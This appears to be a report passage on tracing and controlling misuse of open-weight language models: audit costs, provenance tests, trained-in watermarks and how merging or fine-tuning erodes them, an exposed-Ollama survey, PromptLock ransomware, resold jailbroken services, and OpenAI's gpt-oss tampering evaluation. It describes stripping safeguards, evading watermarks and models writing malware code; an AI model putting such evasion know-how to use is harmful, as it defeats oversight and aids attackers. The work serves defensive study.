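An audit that uses training examples and questions takes several minutes and costs about $1, according to Egler and colleagues. Fine-tuning one of their models through OpenAI cost $120 on average, so a company that sells fine-tuning could cover the audit by raising its price less than 1%. Hugging Face lets people post public models for free, so it collects no fee from them that could cover the audit.

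It would also have millions of models to audit. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), which covers the period up to September 2025, counted 2,107,935 models on the site. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026. If the first count dates from the end of September, the site gained an average of about 3,700 models a day. At $1 per audit, auditing new models at that rate would cost about $1.4 million a year, and auditing all the models already there in February would cost another $2.7 million.

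That money would pay for an agent that detects 20.3% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, but only if the site had the training data. The version that combines ten audits takes at least 11 times as much work, or about $41,000 a day ($15 million a year).

Hugging Face would also have to run each uploaded model on its own chips, whereas Egler and colleagues sent questions to models that OpenAI was already hosting. Running a small model for ten minutes on one chip that rents for $2 an hour would add about 33 cents to an audit. A model the size of GLM-5.3 needs a cluster that rents for about $30 an hour, so the same ten minutes would add about $5.

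Human reviewers could cost more than either. At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent would wrongly flag about 37 of the 3,700 new models each day. If a reviewer could clear each one in an hour, five people could keep up. But some cases would take much longer. *Diff Mining* notes that in past contests to find a model's hidden objective, some teams of researchers failed even after tens of hours. If each flagged model took 20 hours, the site would need more than 90 full-time reviewers.

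A site could save most of this money by auditing only the derivatives of certain models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 180 to 210 new derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models a day in the first seven months of 2026. Auditing those would cost about $200 and produce around two false alarms a day. But the site would have to know which uploads descend from Qwen, and an uploader with something to hide can omit the base model's name or give the wrong one.

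## Tests of descent and watermarks: tracing a copy or its output to the original

A fine-tuned model's weights usually contain evidence of its base model, even if the uploader doesn't name it, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and normally preserves much of their pattern. If the original developer finds a suspicious model, it can run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. The choice of test depends on whether the developer has the model's file, can only send the model questions, or has only text that the model may have written.

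### Comparing the weights

Developers start training from random weights. Two models that start from different random weights keep traces of that difference, even if both train on the same text. A derivative starts from the original model's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test whether two models are related. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the two models began from independent random weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance.

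The test compares hidden units, each of which computes one number from its layer's input. The order of the units comes from the model's random initialization, and any other order would have worked as well, so unit 500 in one model should not resemble unit 500 in an unrelated model except by chance. But fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them, so unit 500 in a derivative still resembles unit 500 in its base model.

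Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that make the overall similarity as high as possible. The test statistic then measures how well the pairs preserve the original order:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the two units in pair i. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. For unrelated models it is usually close to 0.

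The units in two four-unit layers, one from each model, can be paired in 24 ways, so two unrelated models would line up perfectly one time in 24, a p-value of about 4%. With ten units, the chance falls to one in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with four of its derivatives, the p-values were too small for the software to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the derivatives, the mathematics model Llemma, had been further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French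 company Mistral, descends from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

Comparing the models' answers would have been misleading here. The programming model CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its outputs differ more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models do.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts. They used four versions of the test to compare the models at four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

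Someone who wants to hide a copy's origin can rewrite the weights in ways that defeat the basic test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. It matches the models' units twice, using a different set of numbers from the same layer each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It should withstand such rewriting, because changes that preserve the model's answers would normally affect both sets in the same way. The researchers cannot prove that the test's results are exact p-values, but the results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test still recognised a derivative of Llama 2 after they retrained one of its 32 blocks from scratch, whichever block they chose.

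The second test can also compare models of different designs and show which parts they share. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

Neither test shows which model came first. Two separate derivatives of Llama 2 match each other as closely as they match Llama 2, so an investigator needs release dates or other evidence to work out which model came from which. The tests also treat a model as unrelated if its developer trained it from new random weights on another model's answers, a process known as distillation.

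### Sending questions to a suspect model

A company that offers a derivative through a website does not have to reveal the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works without them. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and the possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with several control models known not to be its ancestors. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, the tester concludes that it is a descendant.

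Suppose a suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 36%. With 500 prompts, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is 3.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test detected 89% of the derivatives in one collection and 82% in another. When it identified a parent, it was correct 90–95% of the time. They obtained similar results with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed.

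Using more prompts helps the test find more derivatives, but it also makes slight similarities between unrelated models statistically significant. For example, two medical models from different companies may agree often just because both learned from medical texts. The choice of controls is therefore critical. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls in the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the parents the test identified were correct.

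The published rates also depend on the assumption that the person who made the derivative did not try to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues leave attempts to defeat it to later work.

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can also use that order to test for descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model memorizes recent training examples slightly better than older ones. A derivative keeps traces of the order in which its base model was trained on its data, much as a palimpsest, a parchment erased and reused, often keeps traces of the earlier writing.

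The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage in a large sample of the training data, then checks whether passages used later in training tend to have higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model's probabilities can match the training order only by chance. The developer can therefore calculate an exact p-value without control models.

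The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Five million tokens make about 78,000 passages of 64 tokens each. With that many passages, a correlation of 0.02 is 5.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia derivative and five million for each OLMo derivative. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. In the three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results, the changes that hid their origin had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

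The test also found an apparent error in the documentation of one original model. EleutherAI describes this Pythia model as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the order of the data indicates that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

If a service returns only text, the tester can still estimate the probabilities from its answers. Lack of access to the training data is a bigger obstacle. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their data, so outsiders cannot run the test or check a developer's claim. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

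### Working from text alone

An owner who finds a suspicious social media account cannot query the model behind it. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for text from an unknown source, and both also need the training data in the order it was used.

The first looks for sequences of eight tokens that appear in both the text and the training data, then checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. The paper's summary says that this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but its detailed results suggest that it takes more. With 640,000 tokens from an unaltered Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3, which is no evidence. With 1.28 million tokens, it was 0.025. An account that posted 50 tokens at a time would need more than 25,000 posts to produce that much text. After the model had been trained 10% further, even 19.2 million tokens gave a median p-value of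 0.044.

The second test needs much less text but more computing. The owner starts from a copy of the model saved near the end of training and repeats the rest of the training several times, with the data in a different order each time. If the suspicious text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained versions.

In toy models with three million weights, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With OLMo 2, which has seven billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. Those trials used only two retrained versions for comparison, and using more would probably make the results steadier.

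Fine-tuning weakens this test as well. In the toy models, the test stopped working, even with 32,000 tokens of text, once the suspect had been fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of the original training set. For a model trained on four trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, far more than most people use for fine-tuning, but the toy result may not scale this way.

### Watermarks added while the model writes

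An owner can make text easier to trace by adding a watermark. In one common design, the software that chooses each token uses a secret key and the previous token to mark a share p of the vocabulary. It then makes the marked tokens slightly more likely. A reader sees ordinary prose, but someone with the key can count the marked tokens. If a text of T tokens contains g marked ones, the score is

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p)).

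If a quarter of the vocabulary is marked at each step, a 200-token text without a watermark would contain about 50 marked tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. A text with 80 marked tokens has 30 more than expected, so its z-score is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9 standard deviations. About two in a million texts without a watermark would contain that many or more.

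The result depends on the length of the text. If 20 tokens out of 50 are marked, the share is still 40%, but z is only 2.4. An investigator who flagged every message with a score at least that high would wrongly flag about 14,000 of every million unmarked messages.

The software that runs the model adds this kind of watermark, so someone who runs a downloaded model with other software gets unmarked text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the developer of an open-weight model has to build the watermark into the weights instead.

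### Watermarks trained into the weights

A developer can train a model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. One copy of the model generates text with the watermarking software switched on, and the developer trains a second copy to reproduce its token probabilities. The second copy learns to favour the marked tokens without the software, so the developer can still detect the watermark by counting those tokens.

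GaussMark, another method, changes the weights directly. The developer adds a small random number to each weight in a chosen part of the model and keeps the list of these numbers, ξ, as the key. To test a text, the developer calculates the direction G in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. The score measures how closely this direction agrees with the key:

ψ = ⟨ξ, G⟩ / (σ‖G‖),

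where σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. For text that has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Flagging scores above 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%.

The random numbers have to be small, because larger ones strengthen the watermark but make the model write worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with small ones and then trains the model further, rewarding it for text with a high watermark score while keeping its writing close to good human prose. On 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B, this method detected 98.2% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 71.2% for GaussMark alone and 99.4% for SynthID, Google's watermark for hosted models. A watermark in the weights can therefore be nearly as easy to detect as one added by the software.

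Zhao and colleagues' watermark is only partly robust to paraphrasing, though they describe it as robust. They detected 83.6% of the Llama texts after a light automatic paraphrase but only 27.0% after a heavier one. SynthID's detection rates were lower, at 55.2% and 8.4%.

People who download open-weight models often change the weights for ordinary reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well watermarks in Llama 2 7B survived such changes. They measured detection rates on 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 5%:

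| Change to the model | Watermark learned by imitation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 70% towards the original | 17% | 33% |
| Adapter trained on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
| All weights trained on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
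| All weights trained on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Adapter trained on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| All weights trained on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Each rate comes from 100 texts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Compression is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so it barely affects the watermark. Fine-tuning all the weights on a broad range of text removes most of the watermark.

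The mathematics figures probably overstate how well an investigator could detect the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues measured them on news text, and the watermark faded more in text about mathematics. If the same pattern holds for other subjects, the watermark of a model fine-tuned to write scam emails would fade most in those emails. However, the table does not cover abliteration, which is a much narrower edit than thousands of training steps and may leave more of the watermark intact.

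Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The merges in the table are harsher than most real ones, because a developer would normally publish only the marked version, and all its derivatives would start with the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging. It tests merges of several fine-tuned models and repeated merges, and treats a merge with the unmarked original as a quick worst-case test.

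Training a watermark into a model for longer can also help it survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained one into GPT-2, a small older model, using about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected the watermark in 84% of texts, compared with 73% for the usual version. They caution that this much training would be expensive for current models and that the watermark still might not survive prolonged fine-tuning.

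Zhao and colleagues report that their watermark fades no faster than the older ones and is still useful after 1,500 steps of adapter training, when the older ones are not. It also survived the compression and merging they tested. But all these experiments involve fairly ordinary changes. Someone who sets out to remove a watermark can do so, and only needs the model to stay good at the use they intend.

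### What a match establishes

A match shows where a model or text came from, not whether it is harmful. A hospital's note-taking model and an abliterated model could both descend from Llama 3.3 and get the same result. But a provenance test can identify the base model, which an investigator needs to examine the change with WeightWatch.

If someone discovers a fault in a widely used base model, such as a backdoor, a company can also use a test of descent to find which of its own models descend from it. Nikolić and colleagues give this as one of the main uses of their test. They also mention licence enforcement, since a match can show that a company built its product on a model whose licence it is breaking.

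Everyone who downloads a published model gets the same watermark, so the watermark does not identify who generated a text. Before a public release, a developer could give each early tester a copy with a different key. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, text marked with one key matched other keys only about as often as expected by chance. The different keys could identify which tester's copy had leaked, but they would no longer narrow down the suspects after the public release.

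None of these methods can be used until the owner learns of a file, service or text to test. When a criminal sends text to victims, they may not report it, and the police or companies that receive reports would have to pass the text to someone with the watermark key.

### Tracing every model on a site

Hugging Face already has the files, so it could look for descendants without waiting for someone to suspect a model. Casper and colleagues say that, with current methods, mapping the relationships between models on such a site would take millions of comparisons. That could be an underestimate, since the 2.67 million models on the site in February 2026 form about 3.6 trillion pairs. Comparing each model only with 100 well-known base models would take 267 million comparisons, plus several hundred thousand more each day for new uploads.

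If the site accepted every p-value below 0.05, it would wrongly link about 13 million pairs. The weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem when the models share a design, because related models produce such small p-values that the site could require one below one in a trillion. That threshold should allow almost no chance matches and still find derivatives like the ones in their study. A test that relies on the models' answers would miss such derivatives at that threshold.

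Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its method finds a candidate that is unusually similar to the suspect, sets it aside and repeats the search until no remaining candidate stands out. The resulting set includes all the true relatives with a probability that the tester chooses in advance. Casper and colleagues note that it is also difficult to measure how much each parent contributed.

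Distillation is harder to trace from the weights because the new model starts from its own random weights. A watermark can help if the original developer added one. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate a marked one of the same design, the watermark kept most of its strength in the new model. It might not carry over as well between different designs.

A site could ask uploaders to prove how they made their models, instead of looking for hidden relationships between the models. Cryptographers are developing proofs that a model went through a particular training process, and these proofs can keep the training data private. Casper and colleagues say that producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computation.

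Developers do not seem to be preparing for this. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, and for several image and video models often used for deepfakes. None mentioned watermarks or other provenance methods as a safety measure, although some developers may use them without saying so.

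## The Ollama survey: local models that can be seen from the internet

Outsiders normally cannot test a model on a private computer, but some owners leave the computer open to requests from the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for such computers for 293 days and published their results in January 2026.

The researchers searched for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to other computers by changing one setting. If nothing else blocks the connection, a stranger can then query the program and get details of the models it holds and what they can do.

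### What the scans found

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 hosts (computers running Ollama) in 130 countries, based on 7.23 million observations. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), and about 20% were in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Germany, France, South Korea and India were also among the ten countries with the most hosts.

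Far fewer machines were open at any one time. The scans found about 63,000 hosts (36%) only once. Another 23,000 or so (13%) turned up more than 100 times each and account for nearly 76% of the observations. SentinelOne does not explain how it told one host from another. If it used internet addresses, it would have counted a home computer again each time the internet provider changed that computer's address.

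Most of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the formats in use were compressed to four bits per weight. At that compression, a model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes. The most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

Over 48% of the hosts offered models that can operate other software. A stranger who reaches one of these models may also reach the files or programs connected to it. A spammer can use a model that only generates text for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. An investigator who traces the spam to the computer that generated it may find the owner, who is also a victim, rather than the spammer.

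Finding the owner can be difficult too. SentinelOne could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's machine, but security teams usually have no authority over a computer in someone's home.

### Reading the models' instructions

A system prompt is a standing instruction from the operator that a model receives before each conversation. Newsmax reports that the researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. That is about 1.9% of all the models. The possible harms included hacking, fraud, harassment, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

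These figures measure what the instructions would allow. The survey did not record what people went on to ask, and an instruction to look for weaknesses in a network could come from an attacker or from the network's own security team. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were using this spare capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". But *Silent Brothers* gives no example of a crime committed with one of the exposed machines.

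Reuters also reports hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. The corresponding figure in SentinelOne's own report is 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" system prompt, about one in 870. SentinelOne calls this a minimum because it could count only the prompts that hosts exposed.

A system prompt does not show whether anyone altered the weights. An operator can tell an unaltered Llama model to ignore its safeguards, and it may still refuse. An abliterated model needs no such instruction, so the count of 201 hosts could miss many that run one. Researchers could check by asking each model harmful questions, but they would be using strangers' computers without permission. Sending prompts to trace a model's descent would raise the same problem and would identify only the base model.

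The survey also covers only machines that someone left open to the internet, by mistake or by choice. It could not detect a computer behind an ordinary home router or one with no internet connection, and it covered no programs other than Ollama. Someone who uses a model to commit a crime has good reason to keep the machine unreachable from the internet. The 175,108 hosts are therefore neither a full count of local models nor a representative sample of them.

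### PromptLock

Local models can also leave traces on victims' computers. On 25 August 2025, several versions of an unfamiliar program appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus products to check. Two days later, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment.

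The ransomware PromptLock contained instructions in plain English instead of the finished attack code found in most ransomware. It sent these instructions through Ollama to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran the short programs that the model wrote in reply. ESET found that the programs could search the victim's files, copy selected ones to another computer and encrypt them.

ESET had not seen PromptLock in a real attack, and it knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded the program. The uploaders were researchers at New York University. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of their paper, said that his team had put the program on VirusTotal during final testing and that none of the major antivirus products had flagged it. ESET added the program's origin to its report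 on 3 September. If a criminal had tested such a program in private, ESET would have had nothing to find before the first attack.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype whose model could run on a server the attacker controlled, with the malicious program sending it requests over the internet. The model did not have to be on the victim's computer, although ESET wrote that the prototype used it "locally". The team used open-weight models partly because commercial providers block such requests and suspend the accounts that make them.

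Raz and colleagues used unmodified copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, and both carried out most of the tasks. In one closely monitored run on a simulated company server, the larger model refused to display the contents of private files, but the attack continued and encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files the researchers had planted. An auditor who compared the models' weights with OpenAI's originals would have found no difference.

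### The traces analysts searched for

Antivirus companies often identify malicious software by a signature, a piece of code that stays the same from one attack to the next. The models wrote different code in every run of the prototype, so a signature based on that code would probably miss the next attack. But the program that sends the instructions stays the same. ESET published hashes of seven samples, which let other companies recognise exact copies but not altered ones.

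SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes a broader search for software that relies on a language model. Such software has to contain its prompts and some means of reaching the model. For a hosted model, this usually includes an access key, a long password that identifies the account to the provider. SentinelOne searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for these keys and found more than 7,000 files. Almost all were harmless, and many were ordinary apps in which developers had left a key.

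The search found MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It relies on an OpenAI service withdrawn in November 2023, so it may be the oldest malware of this type yet found. But searching for keys does little to find programs like PromptLock, because a model on the attacker's own server does not need a commercial key.

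Searching for prompts works in both cases. SentinelOne looked for text that read like instructions to a model, extracted it, and had a language model rate how malicious it was. The analysts found many hacking tools this way, though legitimate security testers could also use some of them. SentinelOne gives no detection rate or false positive rate for either search.

Other defences do not examine the model. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a set of six detection rules for PromptLock, flags programs and scripts in unusual folders and suspicious uploads to outside servers. The rules would apply equally to ransomware written entirely by a person. Legitimate software sometimes does the same things, and Splunk classes four of the six rules as signs of an anomaly, so a security team would still have to investigate the alerts.

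The prototype was otherwise fairly quiet. In the monitored run, it exchanged less than 30 kilobytes a second with the model and caused none of the bursts of disk activity typical of ransomware. Raz and colleagues conclude that such an attack could blend in with normal use. Their test may make this look easier than it is, because encrypting nine files takes little work, while an attacker who wanted to lock thousands would have to read and rewrite them all.

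Raz and colleagues suggest monitoring who opens sensitive files, planting decoy files that no legitimate program would open, and restricting connections to outside AI models. An attacker could avoid the connection restrictions by putting the model on the victim's computer, but that would leave a much larger trace. At four bits a weight, a model with 20 billion weights takes up about 10 gigabytes, around a thousand times the size of the prototype's program.

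### "Uncensored" models in criminal hands

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that criminals have since used AI-enabled malware in real operations. But the best-documented examples use hosted models, not local ones. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the Russian hacking group APT28 in July 2025, carried 284 access keys for Hugging Face's hosted service. Such malware could stop working if the provider revoked its keys.

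Advertisements are no more reliable as evidence of altered models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, passed requests to commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that investigators at the security company ThreatDown traced Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that promises "no filters, no guardrails", to the hosted model Grok. In both cases, the underlying model's provider has logs and can suspend accounts.

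Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos found another subscription service, Luciferus, that can generate malware. Given the Xanthorox and Kriminal cases, the word "uncensored" in an advertisement is weak evidence that the seller runs an altered model.

The most detailed 2026 evidence comes from files that criminals left behind. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected prompt logs, configuration files and finished tools from several operations. These records show what people asked the models for, which the Ollama survey and the malware samples cannot show. However, the records over-represent people careless enough to leave them, and most of the logs come from applications that use hosted models.

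One Spanish-speaking criminal set up an AI agent to attack small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the criminal switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one app, and prepared a withdrawal.

The refusal evidently made a difference here, because the criminal had spent a lot of time trying to persuade the first model. But Talos found that most of the people it studied got hosted models to help without much difficulty, so they had little reason to look for an altered one.

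Talos does not name the uncensored model or say where it ran. It could have been an abliterated model on the criminal's own computer, a model never trained to refuse, or a hosted service like Xanthorox. The logs show only that it complied with requests that another model had refused.

Investigators knew more about the model in PromptLock because the program requested gpt-oss-20b by name. But whoever runs the server can give an altered copy the same name. In this case, investigators can identify the model from the researchers' own account of their experiments. Without such an account, they would need the model's file, perhaps from a seized computer, or enough of its text to test the model's origin.

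### Stopping the attack without identifying the model

A company under attack rarely needs to know which model helped the attacker. In the Telegram case, some apps had login checks that an outsider could bypass, and their developers could fix them without learning anything about the AI. Police could follow the stolen cryptocurrency and look for whoever rented the servers. If PromptLock had been real ransomware, its victims would have needed backups and a way to block the uploads, as with any other ransomware.

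Splunk's rules could stop an attack without OpenAI learning that gpt-oss had written the code, let alone whether someone had removed the model's safeguards. A developer therefore cannot use the number of detected attacks to judge how much harm a release has caused.

Ordinary defences also depend on someone noticing the harm. Encrypted files and missing money are hard to overlook, but when a person uses an altered model to plan an attack, or to make illegal images for private use, nobody else may see any evidence until the police seize the computer.

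## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot watch what people do with a model once its weights are public, but it can test beforehand what an altered copy could do. In a tampering evaluation, the developer fine-tunes its own model for harm, as an attacker would, and tests the result. If the altered model would give an attacker little extra help, the copies that nobody can see are less of a worry. If it is dangerous, the developer can still withhold the weights.

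Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of open-weight models have more commonly reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but that figure means little once someone has removed the refusals.

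### The assumed attacker

The imagined attacker has machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it much further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 an hour, a million dollars would buy 500,000 chip-hours, nearly a quarter of that total.

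OpenAI used the same reinforcement-learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models, so in this respect the test probably went further than most attackers could. The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version for biology and another for hacking, and released neither.

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, also cover AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of gpt-oss for this risk, because they judged that the model was far from dangerous in this area and that a little more training would not change that.

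### The biology results

OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web while it worked, and also trained it on specialist questions. Some of these involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early trials showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts in that skill.

Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

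| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
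| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The alteration mattered because the released model refused to answer the test in the first row and so scored zero. A developer who tested only that version would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge.

The sources disagree about which model scored highest in the second row. OpenAI's model card puts o3 first, while Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the card's scores are for the released one, which may explain the difference. A one-point gap is too small to matter much.

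SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

### The hacking results

The hacking version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden code. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, which is a generous measure. If a model has a 5% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

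1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Even so, the extra training made no clear difference. The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points lower than o3.

The team also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks. No model succeeded on any of the five unaided. The paper implies that some succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

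Removing refusals could not improve the hacking results, because the original gpt-oss never refused in these tests. Web search also helped little. The model did not try to search in 74% of its runs, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

An attacker can also attempt each challenge many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, based on a fitted curve that allows for repeated attempts failing in similar ways. They think making that many attempts is feasible for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

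### How OpenAI decided to release the model

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High, and the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after the extra training.

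OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally more capable than an unaltered R1. Partway through the work, other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have had a larger marginal risk.

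The comparison was slightly uneven because the team altered only gpt-oss. But altering the other models could only have raised their scores, which would have made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition.

A more serious weakness is that marginal risk can stay small while total risk grows. Suppose developers accept any release that scores no more than three points above the best existing open-weight model. Ten such releases could raise the best available score by 30 points, although each developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn against this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

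The result is now more than a year old. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* described the open-weight models released in the summer of 2025 as apparently the most capable yet. By August 2026, according to Axios, Z.ai was reporting that GLM-5.3 had beaten two newer closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known security flaws. A developer that wants to show today that its release adds little risk could compare it with far more capable models than OpenAI could, but it can't infer anything about its own model from OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High.

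### Whether the test found the worst case

Wallace and colleagues tried a limited set of alterations to the model and measured the highest score that any of them produced. An alteration they didn't try could produce a higher score, so their figure may underestimate the true worst case but, apart from random error, cannot overestimate it.

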